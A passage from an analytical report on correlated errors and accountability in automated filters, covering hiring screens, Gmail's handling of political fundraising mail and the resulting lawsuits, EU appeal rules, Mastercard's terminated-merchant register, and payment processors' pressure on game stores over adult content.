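Large-scale evidence from software in actual use came four years later. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. The company had trained 555 models on the game results of its clients' existing staff, and some models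 were used for several positions. The model for a position scored each applicant's results and recommended everyone above 0.5. On average, 42% of applications were not recommended. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because a human was unlikely to look at them.

To find out whether rejections clustered on the same people, they calculated a *baseline of independence*. This is the chance that every position would reject its applicant if each kept its actual rejection rate but a different, randomly chosen person applied to each one. If an applicant's results at different positions are unrelated, the share of real applicants rejected everywhere should match the baseline.

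Applicants were rejected from every position they applied to clearly more often than they would have been if the decisions were independent. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten were rejected from all ten. Based on the average rejection rate, independent decisions would reject a person from all four in roughly 3% of cases (0.418⁴) and from all ten in roughly one case in 6,000. The study's own baseline is a fairer comparison because it uses each position's rate, and the positions that frequent applicants chose may have been harder to get than average. The excess remained against that baseline at every number of applications.

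A shared model was only occasionally the cause. Although 42 models served more than one company, few people applied through the same model more than once. More often, different models used the same data, because pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. One poor set of results could therefore count against every application the person made in that period. A poor reputation score for a sender or a card is a close equivalent in fraud filtering, since several separate models may use it as an input.

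Bommasani and colleagues also analysed an older experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American firms, which mostly did not share one screening company. The rejections fitted the baseline, which suggests that the clustering in the pymetrics data isn't a general feature of hiring. But the two datasets differ in other ways. The fictional applications were for entry-level jobs, the experiment recorded callbacks, and Bommasani and colleagues had to decide which résumés to count as the same person.

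In a further simulation, 495 of the company's models assessed 939 real applicants. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But if applicants applied only to positions that people like them had applied to, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Hiring is an imperfect analogy for fraud filters. Filters refuse far fewer people, so being refused everywhere by chance is much rarer and even a weak correlation stands out more. The hiring records also contain rejections, not known mistakes. Some people may have been rejected repeatedly because they were poor candidates, and correlated errors can't be measured without knowing which rejections were wrong.

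### When sharing an algorithm does less harm

Several researchers doubt that a shared algorithm is as bad for people as these results suggest. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) models a labour market with a fixed number of jobs. If every firm uses the same ranking, the top applicants get several offers and can pick the job they like best. The firms they turn down move down the list, so about as many people find work as when firms use different rankings.

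Kim and colleagues tested this with simulated markets of 60 applicants and 30 firms that each had one job. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, on average, when all the firms used one language model than when each firm ranked applicants at random. The single model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications, which helps people with little time to apply. Someone who sent 30 applications instead of one was about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely under random rankings.

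*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether being rejected everywhere by the same hiring filter is a distinct harm. It argues that an applicant rejected by a hundred different filters is as unemployed as one rejected a hundred times by the same filter. It also argues that passing the first screening does a person little or no good if someone else gets the job, particularly if the applicant never learns they passed.

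These objections depend on scarcity, so they mostly fail for email and payments. When a firm hires one candidate, another misses out, but an inbox can accept one legitimate newsletter without refusing another, and a bank can approve one honest purchase without declining another. When one filter corrects another's mistake, an honest user gains and no other honest user loses. The objections are stronger where providers ration something, such as advertising space.

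*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez et al., 2024) found that models equally good at detecting toxic posts could give opposite verdicts on the same post. Changing only the random numbers used to start training could be enough to cause this. If platforms use different models, one may therefore remove a person's post while another keeps it, without a defensible reason for the difference.

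Arbitrary verdicts are a real drawback, but having every platform adopt one of these models would only hide the problem. Its verdicts on the disputed posts would be just as arbitrary, and authors could no longer turn to a platform that might decide differently. That option helps only authors who can reach their audience there. A campaigner whose supporters are all on Facebook gains little if another network would accept the post.

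Using a variety of models can also reduce accuracy. In the simulated markets, employers hired the best people when they used the newest models, even though those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection of models did. A regulator who forced providers to use different models, including poor ones, might reduce shared mistakes but add many new ones.

### Running the test

All of these arguments depend on numbers that providers could measure. They could run the same sample, with the correct answer known for each item, through every filter. For each pair of filters, multiplying the two error rates gives how often both would be wrong on the same item if their errors were independent. This can be compared with how often both are wrong.

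Suppose a regulator sends 10,000 legitimate messages and 2,000 scams through filters A and B.

| | A errs | B errs | Both would err by chance | Both err | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 legitimate messages | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 40 | 0.36 |
| 2,000 scams | 100 | 120 | 6 | 60 | 0.52 |

By chance, both filters would block about one legitimate message (1% × 1.2% × 10,000 = 1.2), but B repeats 40 of A's 100 wrongful blocks. B also misses 60 of the 100 scams that A misses. When the two error rates differ, as here, the formula for *r* becomes (joint rate − *pq*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the second filter's rate. Wrongful blocks and misses need separate calculations, because a shared list of bad senders might lead both filters to block many of the same legitimate messages but miss few of the same scams.

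A sample of 10,000 legitimate messages can be enough. Two filters with 1% error rates whose errors are unrelated would share one error on average, and they would share five or more by chance less than 1% of the time.

Wrong labels are a bigger danger than a small sample. If 0.5% of the 10,000 messages labelled legitimate are really scams, 50 are mislabelled. Two filters that each catch 95% of scams, and err independently, would both block about 45 of them. The test would count these correct decisions as shared mistakes, and they alone would exceed the 40 in the table. Someone can read 40 messages in an afternoon, so the regulator should check every joint error by hand before drawing any conclusion.

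Getting a realistic sample is harder. Email filters assess the sender as well as the text, so a tester who sent everything from one new machine would mostly measure how filters treat unknown senders. To collect the legitimate half of the sample, a regulator could ask a few hundred real businesses to add test mailboxes at each provider to their mailing lists. Testers should not send live scams, so providers would have to score stored copies under supervision. For payments, a bank could borrow Stripe's method by letting through a small random share of the payments that either filter would block and waiting for disputes, though this would allow some extra fraud. Artificial payments like those in Project Hertha avoid that fraud but may not resemble real ones.

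Regulators cannot yet test whether platforms make the same mistakes on influence operations, because there are no trustworthy labels showing which accounts are involved. They can count how often two platforms remove the same accounts, but not how often both are wrong. Platforms that exchange tips will agree even if their detection systems make different mistakes.

A high joint error rate doesn't prove that two filters share a component, because some messages are hard for any filter to classify. Suppose 5% of legitimate messages look so odd that each filter blocks 16% of them, while each blocks only 0.2% of the rest. Each filter's overall error rate is about 1%, but even with no shared components, both would err on the same message about 13 times as often as chance predicts. The regulator can rerun the sample with a suspected common dependency, such as a shared list, switched off. If joint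 errors fall sharply, that dependency was responsible. If they don't, replacing it would achieve little, and the affected users need a person to review their cases.

A buyer can use the result to choose a backup. Suppose a bank wants a second filter to rescore payments that its main filter refuses, and the main filter wrongly refuses 1% of honest payments. One candidate also wrongly refuses 1%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the main filter's. Another wrongly refuses 2%, with a correlation of 0.1. About 50 in every 10,000 honest payments would fail both filters with the first candidate, and about 16 with the second. The bank should do the same calculation for fraud before it decides, because the backup could also approve fraudulent payments that the main filter had refused.

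## Checking whether a wrongly blocked user can get an answer

A second provider can help some wrongly blocked users. The rest need the provider that blocked them to review its decision. Whether it will do so depends on whether it tells users that it has blocked them, whether it gives a reason, whether a person can reverse the decision, and whether anybody outside the company can measure how often it is wrong. A provider might handle every complaint well and still do badly on the last point, because people who don't know they were blocked never complain.

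### The answers for email, payments and posts

| | Email | Card payments | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the provider tell the user? | Yes if it rejects a message, no if it files it as spam | The shopper sees a refusal | Usually, and EU law requires it |
| Does it give a reason? | An error code with a rejection | Seldom to the shopper, though the shop may see a score | EU law requires one |
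| Can a person reverse it? | The recipient can move the message, but the sender has no right to a review | The shop can loosen its own settings, and the shopper can call the bank | Yes in the EU, elsewhere it depends on the platform |
| Can an outsider measure errors? | Partly, with test mailboxes | Hardly | Hardly |

When an email is wrongly blocked, the sender usually suffers more than the recipient but knows less about the block. In early 2018 several advocacy groups noticed that their Gmail subscribers were opening fewer emails. The Markup (2020), a news organisation that investigates technology, analysed data from three of them and from the petition site Change.org. Open rates among Gmail subscribers had fallen by at least 47% relative to those of other subscribers. Because the fall affected only Gmail, readers losing interest in the groups probably didn't cause it. The groups had to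 discover the fall from their own statistics, which didn't show why it had happened.

A shopper at least knows that a payment failed, but may ask the wrong company for a review because either the shop's payment processor or the bank could have refused it.

### Gmail and the 2020 election

The longest public dispute about a filter's mistakes concerns American political mail. Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, created 102 new accounts, 34 each at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They subscribed the accounts to mail from both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates, and collected 318,108 emails between July and November 2020. They left 22 accounts at each service untouched to see what the filters did without guidance from the recipient.

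In those accounts, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican mail and 8.2% of Democratic mail to spam. But Outlook sent 95.8% of Democratic mail and 75.4% of Republican mail to spam, and Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic mail. The recipient's apparent age, sex and ethnicity made no difference.

The researchers, at North Carolina State University, then tested whether the messages themselves explained the gap. They paired each email from one party with a similar one from the other, first by traits such as length, number of links and use of capitals, and then by topic. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points in every comparison, so it is unlikely that Republican mail fared worse only because of how it was written.

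The researchers did not match the pairs by sender reputation, which Gmail also considers. They knew only which server had sent each message. They thought filters were highly unlikely to penalise those servers, because most of the mail from both parties came through large marketing firms. But a sender's domain also has a reputation. In a news report quoted by Election Law Blog, Google objected that the study ignored which candidates had used Google's recommended tools for bulk mail.

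A filter that treats both parties alike can still send far more of one party's email to spam. Suppose 60% of one party's emails and 10% of the other's go to people who never asked for them. If the filter catches 90% of unrequested mail and wrongly blocks 5% of requested mail, it will send 56% of the first party's mail to spam and 13.5% of the second's. The accounts in the study had requested everything they received, so this can explain the results only if Gmail judged the campaigns partly by their record with other recipients. Google told Axios that past user behaviour was the main factor (*Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails*, 2022). Iqbal and colleagues considered a similar explanation possible, and wrote that they had "no reason to believe" the services had created the differences deliberately.

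If this explanation is right, the filter wasn't necessarily partisan, but it still failed some recipients. A supporter who signed up for a campaign's mail could have it sent to spam because other people found that campaign annoying. The study also shows how far users could correct this by moving messages back to the inbox. In a separate set of accounts, the researchers did this with all the mail in the spam folder every five days. After five rounds, Gmail was sending only 5.3% of Republican mail and no Democratic mail to spam. Just reading the messages hardly changed anything, and at Outlook even moving them had little effect.

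### The WinRed warnings

The dispute resumed in the summer of 2025, when Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, complained that Gmail was putting warnings on emails that linked to WinRed, the party's main platform for online donations. The firm sent emails that were identical except for the donation link. According to Townhall, a conservative news site, those linking to WinRed got a warning and went to spam, while those linking to ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent, reached the inbox.

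This test improved on the 2020 study in one respect, by keeping the wording and sender the same. If the firm reported the results accurately, the link caused the difference, but the test doesn't establish why Gmail flagged it. A third version linking to a non-political site with an equally bad reputation would have helped. If Gmail had flagged that version too, reputation would have been the likelier explanation.

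There was evidence that WinRed's reputation was bad. SURBL, a shared list of domains that appear in spam and malicious messages, had marked some of WinRed's domains as a risk. SURBL's evidence comes from *spamtraps*, email addresses that exist only to catch unsolicited mail. Atro Tossavainen of Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company that runs its own traps, told Krebs on Security (2025) that WinRed's emails reached its traps far more often than ActBlue's did. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, SURBL's chief executive, reported the same pattern and blamed mailing lists that fundraisers had harvested or bought.

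Trap hits are good evidence that somebody is mailing addresses without permission, but they have limits as an explanation of what Gmail did. They are counts, so a platform whose clients send twice as much mail will hit twice as many traps even if its lists are equally clean. Some of the Koli-Lõks traps use domains that once belonged to other people, so a few hits may come from an old list with a genuine subscriber on it. The company's graph showed a nearly fourfold rise in WinRed hits in the last week of July. Google's support staff had confirmed by 22 July that Gmail was treating WinRed links as suspicious, so that rise can't have caused the warnings, though the longer-term difference that Dijkxhoorn described could have.

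Many campaigns also share WinRed's payment page. If one campaign buys a list of addresses, a careful campaign that links to the same page can suffer for it, as Scaleway's customers did because of their neighbours. Google reportedly stopped using SURBL after the dispute. That would protect WinRed from SURBL's listings, right or wrong, but not from complaints by Gmail users.

SURBL did give WinRed an explanation. Dijkxhoorn said that the company asked about the listing, showed no interest in the causes he suggested, and answered only that SURBL was interfering in American elections. WinRed did not respond to Krebs on Security, so this is one party's account. But the Republican newsletter itsthedoomscroll agrees with part of it, arguing in *They Not Like US* that its side was treated unfairly and "ALSO" abused its lists. Democratic fundraisers are not blameless either. data4democracy describes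 an industry of consultants who flood older people with Democratic appeals.

On 28 August 2025 Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, warned the head of Google's parent company that partisan filtering could be an unfair or deceptive practice. His letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (2025), relied on press coverage, comments that Republican committees had submitted to the agency and a pending lawsuit. It cited a leaked video of Google executives upset by the 2016 election as evidence of motive. The letter adds legal pressure but no new evidence of bias, because it offered no measurements of its own. Google replied that its filters "apply equally" to all senders, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with "partisan" spam filters*.

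Republicans later ran a test to answer Google's point about user behaviour. Townhall (2026) reported that the Inbox.GOP project tracked about 12,000 emails and found that 64% of the Democratic ones reached the inbox, compared with 46% of the Republican ones. The test accounts opened and clicked on both parties' mail equally. This rules out the accounts' own behaviour as the cause of the gap, but not complaints by millions of other recipients.

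### How many donations did the filter cost?

After the 2022 study, Republicans estimated that Gmail had cost them $1.5 billion in the 2020 election cycle. According to Fox News, they had raised $737 million from Gmail users through WinRed, and they reasoned that only 32% of their mail had been delivered. The sum is

$737 million / 0.32 − $737 million ≈ $1.57 billion.

This estimate assumes that each message in the spam folder would have raised as much as each message in the inbox. That is unlikely, because Gmail tends to deliver mail to people who want it, and a supporter who sees three appeals out of ten may give as much as one who sees all ten. The estimate also applies a rate from untouched new accounts to real donors. With the 5.3% rate from accounts in which mail was rescued from spam, the same formula gives about $42 million. Neither figure is reliable, and the difference between them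 shows how much the result depends on the choice of accounts.

*Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations*, a newspaper opinion piece by Buzzetti, the head of a conservative advocacy group, gives a newer estimate of the loss. Any count of donations that never happened needs a similar assumption about what people would have given. Google could measure the loss by letting a small random share of the suspect mail through, as Stripe does with payments, and asking campaigns how much that mail raised. Buzzetti's main complaint is that four mailbox companies decide which appeals arrive and nobody can hold them to account, which would still apply if the loss were small.

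### A published rule for campaigns

On 8 September 2026, eight weeks before the midterm elections, Google began to let political senders bypass Gmail's usual filtering through its Verified Sender Program. A campaign or committee must be registered with an election authority, pass identity and background checks by the non-profit Campaign Verify, and keep its rate of spam reports below 0.3% over 14 days (Greenwood, 2026, *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*). Google can suspend a sender that doesn't stay below that rate, and the sender's mail then goes back through the ordinary filter (Horne, 2026, *Gmail is making it harder to ignore political fundraising emails*). Recipients can still block or unsubscribe from a verified sender.

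Google already applied the same 0.3% limit to other bulk senders. An ordinary sender who stays below it can still end up in the spam folder, whereas a verified campaign knows what it must do to stay out. The arrangement burdens recipients. Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Google had created a "VIP lane" and that users would be flooded with political spam. Slawson (2024) explains in *Political Spam* that American anti-spam law does little to restrain political senders because it covers commercial mail but not political mail.

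Opponents can also abuse a fixed limit. Suppose a small campaign sends 700 supporters 14 emails each over two weeks, and three opponents join the list and report every message they receive. If Google counts each report, there are 42 reports on 9,842 emails, or 0.43%, and the campaign loses its status.

The programme could produce better evidence about bias in Gmail than any earlier test, though it can't settle whether Gmail was biased before. Recipients seldom report mail that is already in their spam folder, so complaint rates normally reflect only the mail that the filter let through. Verified mail isn't filtered this way, so if Google published the complaint rates of both parties' verified senders, outsiders could see whether recipients object more to Republican mail.

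### Why the sender lost in court

The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022, claiming that Gmail had diverted its mail to spam at the end of each month. Google's first defence was Section 230, the American law that limits the liability of online services, including when they restrict, in good faith, material they consider objectionable. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, a federal court in California had earlier ruled that such material includes marketing email.

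The RNC then added that the diversions had stopped abruptly once it sued, although it was sending even more mail. In July 2024 the judge found that this timing made bad faith plausible enough that the immunity did not end the case at that stage. *Court Blows Up Gmail's Section 230 Protection*, a commentary by the law professor Goldman, calls this a terrible precedent because any spammer can invent a story about bad faith and force a provider into a long lawsuit. That worry is reasonable, but an immunity that no allegation could overcome would also protect deliberate discrimination.

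Google won anyway, because the RNC could not identify a law that the alleged conduct had broken. The judge held that California's civil rights statute did not cover political affiliation and that email providers were not common carriers, which are businesses such as railways that must serve everyone. The judge found no substantial harm to Gmail's users, who could still open their spam folders. The RNC had suffered the financial harm, but the consumer law it relied on protects users and competitors, and the RNC was neither.

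The federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal of the Republican National Committee's (RNC's) lawsuit against Google on 16 January 2026. Goldman (2026) summarises the court's reasons in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*: the RNC was not a Gmail customer, had no special relationship with Google, and could not get an order against conduct that it said had ended in 2022. The judges also feared that a duty of care towards senders would deter useful filtering. The ruling is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later cases, but it leaves the RNC with no remedy unless the Supreme Court intervenes.

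The courts ruled that the sender was the wrong party to complain, without deciding whether Gmail was biased. The recipients might be the right party, but each has lost too little to sue. TechFreedom, a think tank that supported Google, argued that courts aren't equipped to second-guess a filter whose decisions are probabilistic and constantly changing. If so, wrongly blocked senders need some other way to get a hearing.

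### Reasons and appeals in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act gives blocked social media users a way to get an answer. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user, state the facts and the rule it relied on, and say whether software made the decision. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The smallest platforms are exempt from the complaint rules.

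A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fee if the user wins. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

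A platform can reverse about half of the removals that users appeal even if few of its removals are wrong. Suppose it removes a million posts, 10,000 of them wrongly. If 5% of the wronged authors appeal but only 0.05% of the others do, there will be 500 justified appeals and 495 unjustified ones. About half will succeed, although the platform was wrong only 1% of the time. If every author were equally likely to appeal, the same success rate would mean that half the removals were wrong. Reversals show that appeals correct real mistakes, but measuring the error rate requires a random sample of removals, including those that nobody contested.

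The Act requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, but the platforms produce these figures themselves. The complaint and dispute rules apply only to online platforms, a category that excludes email, so they don't cover Gmail's spam folder. They also don't cover a payment processor that closes a shop's account.

### The register of terminated merchants

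A closed account can lead to a much longer exclusion. Processors must add a shop to MATCH, a register run by Mastercard, if they close its account for reasons such as fraud, money laundering, failing to protect card data or too many disputed payments. They must also check the register before they accept a new shop. An entry names the owners as well as the business, so starting a new company doesn't necessarily help.

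An honest shop can meet the test for disputes through bad luck. Under Mastercard's rules, a shop meets it when the number of disputes in a month exceeds 1% of its Mastercard sales and the disputes total at least $5,000. A shop that makes 400 such sales in a month meets both conditions if cardholders dispute five $1,000 purchases made with stolen cards. If its processor then closes the account, the shop stays listed for five years.

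Mastercard's rules allow an entry to be removed early only if the processor that made it says it was a mistake or, if the entry concerned card data, confirms that the shop now meets the security standard. Mastercard doesn't check whether an entry is accurate, and a shop that asks it for help has to go back to the processor that reported it. That processor has already ended the relationship and gains nothing by reopening the case. The shop may not even know about the entry until another processor turns it down.

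In principle the register is only for information. Processors may still accept a listed shop, and some specialise in doing so at higher fees. But a new processor sees only a code for the reason a shop was listed and would bear the losses if the entry were right, so refusing is safer. There is no public figure for how many entries are mistaken. Mastercard could let an independent reviewer see the evidence and correct an entry, which would cost little compared with five years of lost card sales.

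### Does an explanation help attackers?

Providers often reply that if they explained their decisions, fraudsters would learn how to avoid being blocked. How much an explanation would help fraudsters depends on what they can already find out by trial and error.

If a filter blocks a message because of one of 16 traits, a spammer can find out which one in four tests, each time changing half of the remaining candidates and seeing whether the message gets through. For email these tests are almost free, because a spammer can open Gmail accounts and watch where the messages land, as the North Carolina researchers did. A shop that sends one newsletter a month is unlikely to know how to do this. A short reason, such as "too many recipients reported your mail", could therefore save the shop months while saving the spammer only a few minutes.

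The case for withholding exact reasons is stronger when attackers lose something with each test. A thief with stolen card numbers uses up a card with each suspicious purchase, so four tests might use up four cards. Telling the thief exactly why a purchase was refused would save most of them, and could also reveal which cards are still usable. An influence operator may need weeks to build a convincing account, so Meta would be foolish to tell the operator which shared device exposed the network.

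Even then, the provider can often name the offence without revealing its detection method. SURBL could tell WinRed that its mail was reaching spamtraps without listing the addresses. A bad sender who had the addresses would delete them and keep mailing everyone else on a bought list. A provider can also give detailed reasons only to a human reviewer or an outside body that keeps them confidential.

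European law exempts platforms from giving reasons when they remove deceptive commercial content posted in bulk. This avoids helping scammers evade the filter, but an honest business mistaken for a bulk scammer gets no reason either, though it needs one more than most. The platform should at least tell the business which category its content was placed in. The objections to giving reasons don't apply to publishing an overall error rate, because knowing that a filter wrongly blocks one message in a thousand doesn't help anyone get a particular message through.

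### What a clean test of 3,000 messages proves

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 legitimate messages through a filter and it blocks none of them. The true rate of false positives could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The largest *p* that would produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%.

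The auditor can say with 95% confidence that the filter wrongly blocks fewer than about one legitimate message in 1,000. If the filter blocks none of the *n* legitimate messages in a test, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/*n*, so the auditor would need 30,000 messages to show a rate below 0.01%.

A rate of 0.1% isn't necessarily good. In the earlier example of a million payments, it would mean 999 wrongly refused customers, more than the 800 frauds the filter stopped. The test can also reject good filters. One with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 items without a mistake. A larger sample that allows a few errors is fairer.

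| Legitimate items | Most errors allowed to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance that a filter with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 20,000 | 12 | 79% |

The auditor must draw the items at random before the filter acts on them. A sample from inboxes would contain no wrongly blocked mail, and a sample from the spam folder wouldn't show how much good mail got through. The provider shouldn't know which items are in the test, or it could treat them more leniently.

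An overall result can also hide a high rate of wrongful blocking in one group. If only 30 of the 3,000 messages come from small charities and none is blocked, the auditor knows only that the rate for small charities is probably below 9.5%. An auditor who wants the 0.1% assurance for both Republican and Democratic mail needs 3,000 legitimate messages from each party.

Detecting a gap as large as the one in 2020 would take far fewer messages, since 68 blocked out of 100 from one party and 8 out of 100 from the other could hardly be chance. Agreeing on which political messages are legitimate is harder. Google has defined spam as whatever the user doesn't want, which an auditor can't observe. A workable rule would count a message as legitimate if the recipient signed up for that sender's mail and has not unsubscribed. Campaigns would have to show where they got each address in the sample, which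 would be difficult for those that bought their lists.

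## Judging how much power a provider gains over users

An audit of this kind can show that a filter seldom blocks honest people by mistake, but it can't show what a provider could make those people do by threatening to block them. A company with a nearly perfect filter may still have a lot of power over users who have no alternative.

### What a refusal costs

A shop that loses its payment processor can find another or stop taking cards, and it will normally choose whichever costs less. If card sales bring in $100,000 of profit a year and switching to another processor would cost $3,000, including sales missed during the switch, the current processor has little leverage, because the shop will leave rather than obey a demand that costs more than that. If every other processor turns the shop away, perhaps because it is on Mastercard's register of terminated merchants, it would put up with a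 demand costing nearly $100,000 a year.

The threat doesn't have to be certain. If the user thinks the provider will carry it out with probability *q*, obeying is cheaper when the demand costs less than

*q* × the smaller of *V* and *R*.

Suppose an online game store earns $10 million a year, including $300,000 from adult games, and has no substitute for card payments. If its processor tells it to drop the adult games, the store will comply when it sees more than a 3% chance of losing card payments altogether. Declining payments only for the adult games could cost the store $300,000 at most. By putting the rest of the store's income at risk, the processor can get the games removed even for customers who would have paid some other way.

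Market share is only a rough guide to leverage. A Gmail user can open an account elsewhere in minutes, although moving years of contacts takes longer. A shop that sends a newsletter can't replace Gmail, because its customers choose their own email providers. Google therefore has much more leverage over the people who write to its users than over the users themselves.

A provider can use this power for its own purposes. Private groups and governments can also press it to refuse someone service. Governments can do this by law or by making the provider nervous.

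### Refusal by score and refusal by policy

A filter refuses by score when it blocks a payment or message that it estimates is probably abusive. A provider refuses by policy when it doesn't want a certain kind of customer, even if those customers are honest. Sanctions also count as refusal by policy, but a state imposes the policy.

| Ground for refusal | Example | What could change the outcome |
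|---|---|---|
| Fraud score | A purchase from an unfamiliar device | Proof that the customer is genuine |
| Provider's policy | A legal business that a bank finds embarrassing | A new policy at the bank |
| Law | A person on a sanctions list | A government decision |

When a card is refused, the customer sees the same refusal whatever the reason. The United States has sanctioned Nazhat Shameem Khan, a deputy prosecutor at the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and genocide. In the Associated Press article *Cut off by their banks and even iced out by Alexa*, she says that when a card fails, she is never sure "whether this is just a glitch or whether this is the sanction".

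American banks often have a legal reason not to explain why they closed an account. A bank that suspects a customer of crime can file a confidential report with the authorities, but it commits an offence if it tells the customer about the report or the information behind it, according to Phillips, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters to Payment Industry*. Because banks can't explain closures over suspected money laundering, a bank that closes an account over politics can conceal its reason by also declining to explain.

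A fraud score can also be hard to tell apart from a policy decision. Payment companies generally treat adult content as high-risk, partly because some customers later deny having bought it. A model trained on disputed payments may therefore give high fraud scores to shops that sell it, even though nobody decided to exclude them. A provider that did want to exclude them could add the category to the model's inputs and call the result a fraud score.

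Someone with access to the filter could measure how much a shop's category affects refusals, but a refused shop could not. Suppose a processor refuses 30% of adult shops and 5% of others, and an auditor reruns the applications with the category hidden. If refusals of adult shops drop to 12%, the category accounts for 18 of the 25 points between the two groups. Only the processor could find out whether those 18 points were justified, by accepting some adult shops at random and counting the disputes.

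Internal records may also be unreliable evidence of a provider's power over users. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase repeatedly declined services to a conservative retailer between 2021 and 2023, and that employees later edited the bank's records to remove references to the retailer's politics.

### Google, Yahoo and Microsoft write the rules for bulk mail

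In October 2023 Google openly used its leverage over bulk senders. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced that from February 2024 Gmail would require them to authenticate their mail, offer one-click unsubscribing and stay under a limit on spam reports. Yahoo backed the change and introduced similar rules. Microsoft followed in May 2025 for its consumer addresses, with the same threshold of 5,000 messages (*Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*). It had planned to send failing mail to the junk folder but decided to reject it, partly to avoid confusing senders and recipients about why it was in junk (announcement quoted in Windows Report, *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*).

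The email authentication standards were years old, but many domain owners ignored them until the large providers threatened to refuse their mail. *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, a page from Valimail, which sells authentication services, reports that 2.5 million domains published new authentication records in the first sixty days of 2024. It also relays Google's own finding that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a fall of 265 billion in 2024. If both of Google's figures describe the same mail, the total fell from about 408 billion messages to 143 billion.

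That is a large effect, though it doesn't measure fraud. Authentication makes it harder to forge a bank's address, but a scammer can still register a new domain and authenticate it.

The new requirements burdened some senders more than others. In a survey by Mailgun, a company that sends email for businesses, 36.9% of senders had never heard of them. Many of these senders sent too little mail for the rules to apply, but a Yahoo manager advised any organisation that regularly sends mass mail to consider itself a bulk sender, however much it sends. Google makes the status permanent, so a charity that once sent an appeal to 5,000 Gmail users remains a bulk sender. If it now writes to 600 of them a day, two complaints in a day put it above the 0.3% limit.

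*Email Deliverability*, a post on a company blog, describes charities and political groups with volunteer technicians and old software whose mail went to spam almost overnight. The post gives no data for this, or for its claim that small senders below the threshold barely noticed. A critic writing for MarTech, a marketing trade site, expected honest senders to pay for extra staff time and software. Those costs seem worth paying to meet a published standard that also protects the senders' own names from forgery, but they are harder to justify for a village charity with no technician.

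Even after a sender complies with these published rules, its mail still passes through a filter it can't inspect. *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions*, by Gallagher, describes Study Hall, a newsletter about journalism jobs with some 50,000 subscribers, whose open rate fell from around 80% to 10%. Some copies carried phishing warnings. The four employees of the company that owned it filled in Google's appeal form but never got a clear answer. A few months later the newsletter began to reach inboxes again, and they still didn't know what had gone wrong. Nothing suggests that the bulk-sender rules caused the trouble. But a company that doesn't know why its mail is being filtered may drop whatever it suspects is the cause. Study Hall's co-founder suspected a partner's contest or the advertising links.

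Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compare the history of spam filters with that of ad blockers and two other technologies. They conclude that inboxes improved greatly while people's organised capacity to challenge the filtering collapsed. They partly blame the industry forum that sets many email standards, because it gives outsiders little chance to take part. Powerful senders can still win concessions, as American campaigns did when Google let verified political senders bypass Gmail's usual filtering, whereas Study Hall had only a web form.

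### Who removed the adult games?

In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, published an open letter asking payment companies including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal to stop handling payments for sites that sold games depicting rape, incest and child sexual abuse. Within days Valve, which runs Steam, the largest shop for PC games, banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed hundreds of titles. Soon afterwards Itch.io, a smaller site for independent developers, hid all its adult games from search, including many that nobody had complained about.

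The parties gave different accounts of who had demanded this:

- Collective Shout took credit for the pressure. It said that it had gone to the payment companies because Steam ignored its complaints, and that it had objected only to games with those themes.
- Valve said that its processors had told it some games might break their rules, and that losing payment methods would stop customers from buying anything else on Steam.
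- Mastercard denied having evaluated any game or required any restriction, and said it allowed all lawful purchases.
- Valve answered that Mastercard had declined to talk to it directly and had dealt with the processors and their banks. These had rejected Valve's policy of selling whatever was legal, and had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could harm its brand.
- Itch.io said that it had acted in a hurry to protect its ability to take payments for all its developers. Stripe, one of its processors, attributed its own limits on sexual content to its banks.

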